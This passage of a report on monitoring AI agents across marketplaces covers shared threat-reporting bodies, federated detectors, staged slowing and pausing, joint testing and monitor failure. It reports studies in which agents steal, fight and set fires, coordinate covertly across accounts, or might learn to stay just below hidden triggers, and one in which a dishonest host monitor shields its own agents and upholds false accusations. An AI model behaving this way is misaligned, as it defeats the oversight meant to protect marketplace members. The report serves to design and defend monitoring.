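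An independent body could cover several platforms. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI, modelled on the bodies that companies in other industries use to share threat reports. It leaves open who could join, who would see which information, who would pay, and how the body would make decisions. The US government's AI Action Plan also calls for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security. *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that the government's version would serve critical infrastructure sectors that use AI but leave out the companies that develop the most advanced models.

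An ISAC that collected only incident reports would miss the rise from 12% to 13%, because no company would think it had an incident to report. Members would have to send routine figures as well.

The body's independence also depends on its funding. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that the organisations best placed to monitor AI rely on short-term grants and depend in various ways on the companies they monitor. It recommends multi-year funding from outside the industry. Cloud companies and model providers hold the most useful data, and the paper describes voluntary sharing with incentives, like the arrangements banks use against fraud, as a realistic way to obtain them.

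Summary statistics require the least disclosure. Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder (2023), in *Federated Epidemic Surveillance*, designed a method for hospitals that won't share even their patient counts. Each hospital tests its own data for a surge and sends out only the result of the test. One way to combine the results, known as Stouffer's method, turns each into a number of standard errors, z, and calculates

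Z = (z₁ + … + z_N) / √N

In the 16-company example, each z is 0.97, so Z = 16 × 0.97 / 4 ≈ 3.9. This matches the pooled calculation, although no company has revealed how many cases it handled. If the companies differ in size, the larger ones should get more weight. Checking only the company with the largest rise would not work, because there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 16 has a rise this large by luck.

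Companies can share a little more through *federated learning*. Each company trains a copy of the same detection model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a coordinator, which averages them and sends back the updated version.

### What experiments have measured

No published experiment seems to have measured detection across real companies' AI agents. The closest is a simulation in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which divided records of agents' work among four imaginary operators. Each operator's detector represented a task as a graph of which agent sent messages to which, and gave every agent a risk score. The operators shared updates to the detector but not their records.

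Yu and colleagues measured how often a detector gives an unsafe run a higher score than a safe one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The shared detector did better than detectors trained on one operator's data alone on all three collections of agent runs, scoring 0.73 against 0.67, 0.90 against 0.76, and 0.68 against 0.58. It also did at least as well as an existing detector trained on all the data in one place, but Yu and colleagues had changed the design too, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

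In another test, each operator's agents did a different kind of work. A detector trained on one operator's work averaged only 0.54–0.57 on the others'. This suggests that a company can't just use another's monitor and has to contribute its own data to get a useful one.

However, every task in these experiments stayed within one operator. The operators helped each other learn what unsafe runs look like, but the experiments didn't test whether the detector could find a problem spread across several operators, like Y's late deliveries to thirty buyers.

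Banks have tested something closer to that. Google Cloud's Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) explain that a bank struggles to detect fraud that passes through several banks when it sees only its own data. In 2025 the payments network Swift ran trials with 13 financial institutions. One trial used federated learning on ten million artificial transactions, and Swift (2025) reported that the shared model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. In another, institutions could check intelligence about suspicious accounts with one another in real time. The results are promising, but they are Swift's own, and artificial fraud may be easier to find than real fraud. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

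Lyu and colleagues used real data on COVID-19 admissions at US hospitals. They set their methods so that nine in ten alerts were correct. Combining the hospitals' statistical test results detected 95% of the surges that the full pooled data would have revealed, compared with 62% for the largest hospital alone. For insurance claims, which were spread more thinly over more places, the figures were 76% and 62%. The largest site alone did better than an unweighted combination only when it held about 65% or more of the data. A marketplace with one dominant seller might therefore gain little from sharing unweighted results.

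An early warning is not useful to every member. *SEPIA* (2009) presents a way to combine several organisations' network data privately, and examines a disruption to the internet phone service Skype that reached the organisations at different times. With the combined data, one of the worst-affected organisations could have had almost a day's warning, but the same warning would have been a false alarm for another. *SEPIA* suggests including in each warning how many organisations the problem has reached and which services it affects, so that each member can judge whether to act.

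Agents can also coordinate covertly across many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that combining evidence across accounts helped to detect this in simulated traffic at one provider.

### Slowing or stopping agents in stages

Agents can act faster than people can investigate an alarm, so a monitor may need to trigger limits automatically. Reid and colleagues propose that the platform first limit how often agents may act, then slow activity further, and pause the whole system only as a last resort. Clearance periods would also slow agents down.

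The reason for using stages is that a mild response costs less when the alarm is false. Suppose that pausing a marketplace for an hour prevents $320,000 of losses if the alarm is real and wastes $80,000 if it isn't. Slowing the marketplace down prevents $160,000 and wastes $10,000. If q is the probability that the alarm is real, the expected gains are

pausing: 320,000q − 80,000(1 − q)

slowing: 160,000q − 10,000(1 − q)

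Slowing is worthwhile once q exceeds about 6%, and pausing becomes the better choice above about 30%.

These figures include everyone's losses, but whoever sets the threshold may bear only some of them. A marketplace that depends on sales fees may wait too long to act. An independent body that is blamed for missed failures, but not for false stops, may act too readily. It would be safer for buyers and sellers to agree on the threshold and leave the operator to apply it.

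They also need to decide who pays for a false stop. If the agreement doesn't cover this, the cost falls on whoever had an urgent order. After a one-day pause, extending all delivery dates by a day would protect Y from a claim, but it wouldn't restart X's production line. Making the operator pay would discourage it from stopping anything. A fund that all members pay into seems fairer, since they all benefit from the protection.

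Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact triggers so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. Stock markets usually publish theirs, which can cause a different problem. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day after 7%. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days. The regulator then suspended it, acknowledging that the limits had drawn prices towards them. Traders had apparently rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

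Secret thresholds make it hard for members to tell whether the operator treats everyone alike. As one compromise, the operator could put a hash of its thresholds in a shared log before they take effect and reveal them after they expire. Members could then check past stops against the revealed thresholds without knowing the current ones.

Blocking a harmful action may also be better than punishing the agent afterwards. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where agents could steal, fight and set fire to buildings. Software that refused forbidden actions before they took effect prevented all of these offences. When agents were punished afterwards instead, the median time before a punished agent offended again was one hour of game time. One agent, whose instructions encouraged such behaviour, committed most of the offences, and every agent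 ran on a version of xAI's Grok, so other agents might respond differently. But the result is a reason not to assume that suspending an agent for a day will stop it from offending again.

### Testing agents together before deployment

Testing could reveal some of these failures before agents do any real work. Reid and colleagues propose that a marketplace require its members to test their agents together, in a copy of the marketplace with no real orders, and share the results. If X's, Y's and Z's agents had handled a few practice orders, someone would probably have noticed that the parts kept arriving three days late.

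Without such an arrangement, X can only test its agent against simulated partners. The easiest way is to use copies of its own agent as sellers, but a copy would also read "deadline" as the arrival date. Every practice order would arrive on time because the simulated seller shares an assumption that the real one lacks. X could make its simulated sellers behave differently, but to expose this misunderstanding it would have to think of it first.

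Simulated partners are also a poor guide to conflicts of interest. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures, such as deceptive bargaining, arise only when the two sides' goals actually differ.

Joint tests have limits too, because a marketplace with 50 agents has 19,600 possible groups of three, and each agent may change whenever its vendor updates the model. Each group would also need more than one test, since Hyland-Wood and colleagues found large differences between runs with identical rules. The marketplace would have to focus on testing the combinations that handle the most valuable orders and repeat those tests after major updates.

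Test results also go out of date as the market changes. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent passes its tests in a market with a handful of similar agents, but six months later dozens are competing for the same few slots and have adapted their strategies. Tests can't rule out bad behaviour either, since an agent may act differently when the incentives are real. Joint testing is good at finding common misunderstandings, but catching rare ones will still require a monitor.

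### Trade secrets and competition law

Companies may object that a shared monitor would expose their business. Lyu and colleagues note that hospitals are reluctant to share even total patient numbers, which can reveal their market share or make them look worse than a competitor. A published total can also expose a company's figure if only two contribute, since each can subtract its own to find the other's. An exchange should therefore publish nothing until enough members have contributed.

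More technical summaries can also reveal more than they seem to. Yu and colleagues did not let operators exchange embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, because earlier research had shown how to recover the text from them almost word for word. Updates to a shared model are safer, but attackers can sometimes extract training data from them.

Competition law raises a different problem, because sharing information between competitors can reduce competition. In 1992 the European Commission banned a scheme that gave tractor makers in the UK detailed figures on one another's sales. The Commission argued that in a market with so few sellers, these figures would discourage the makers from competing, even though they weren't exchanging prices. The EU's highest court upheld the ban in 1998.

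Old data are less risky to share but also less useful. Until regulators withdrew it in 2023, US guidance for healthcare companies treated an exchange of price or cost data as generally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed to each figure. A monitor that had to wait three months could not have saved any of the thirty buyers' orders.

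It is probably best for a neutral operator to receive fresh figures and send out only alarms. The operator also has to choose carefully who receives each alarm. For example, if five sellers' prices start to rise together, it should tell the marketplace or the competition authority rather than the sellers, because an alarm would confirm to each seller that the others were following.

### When the monitor is the problem

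If a central monitor breaks down, every member loses protection at once, and a dishonest operator can use it to protect some members at the expense of others. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested the second possibility by dividing their town's agents among three organisations, one of which ran the central system that enforced the rules.

There were no offences when the host was honest, but when it cheated, it let through 71 offences by its own organisation's agents and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. It also upheld all 55 of its false accusations against innocent agents. The other organisations' agents kept filing complaints without success, and none of them proposed expelling a cheating agent, although the rules allowed it.

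The researchers then replaced the host with a shared record of signed actions, which each organisation checked for itself. The same attempts to cheat produced no offences and no false convictions in ten runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues were testing a record system they had designed themselves, though they registered their plans in advance and published their code and data. The agents also couldn't attack the system, which a real adversary might try to do.

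A shared record like this can enforce only rules that software can check exactly. It could reject an acceptance that lacked a read-back, but it couldn't detect a misunderstood word or analyse patterns across many orders. A marketplace could use such a record for its fixed rules, use a central monitor to look for patterns, and let an outside auditor inspect the data.

A monitor can also fail because it runs on the same language model as the agents it watches. If the model treats "deadline" as the dispatch date, a monitor built on it may not flag Y's acceptance as a mistake. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two agents on the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, which suggests that this risk is serious. Reid and colleagues note that the shared rules can require members to disclose which models they use.

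Running the monitor on a different model should help, but it doesn't guarantee good judgement. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, one AI model decided which runs in the largest collection were unsafe, and a second model agreed with it only moderately (a kappa of about 0.4). When the agents switched to another model, the detector's score on that collection fell from 0.73 to 0.64, even after retraining. A shared monitor therefore needs retesting whenever many members change models.

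Simple measurements avoid much of this difficulty. Counting escalations, for example, doesn't require a language model, so the monitor can't repeat the agents' misreadings, as long as the counts don't come from the agents' own reports.
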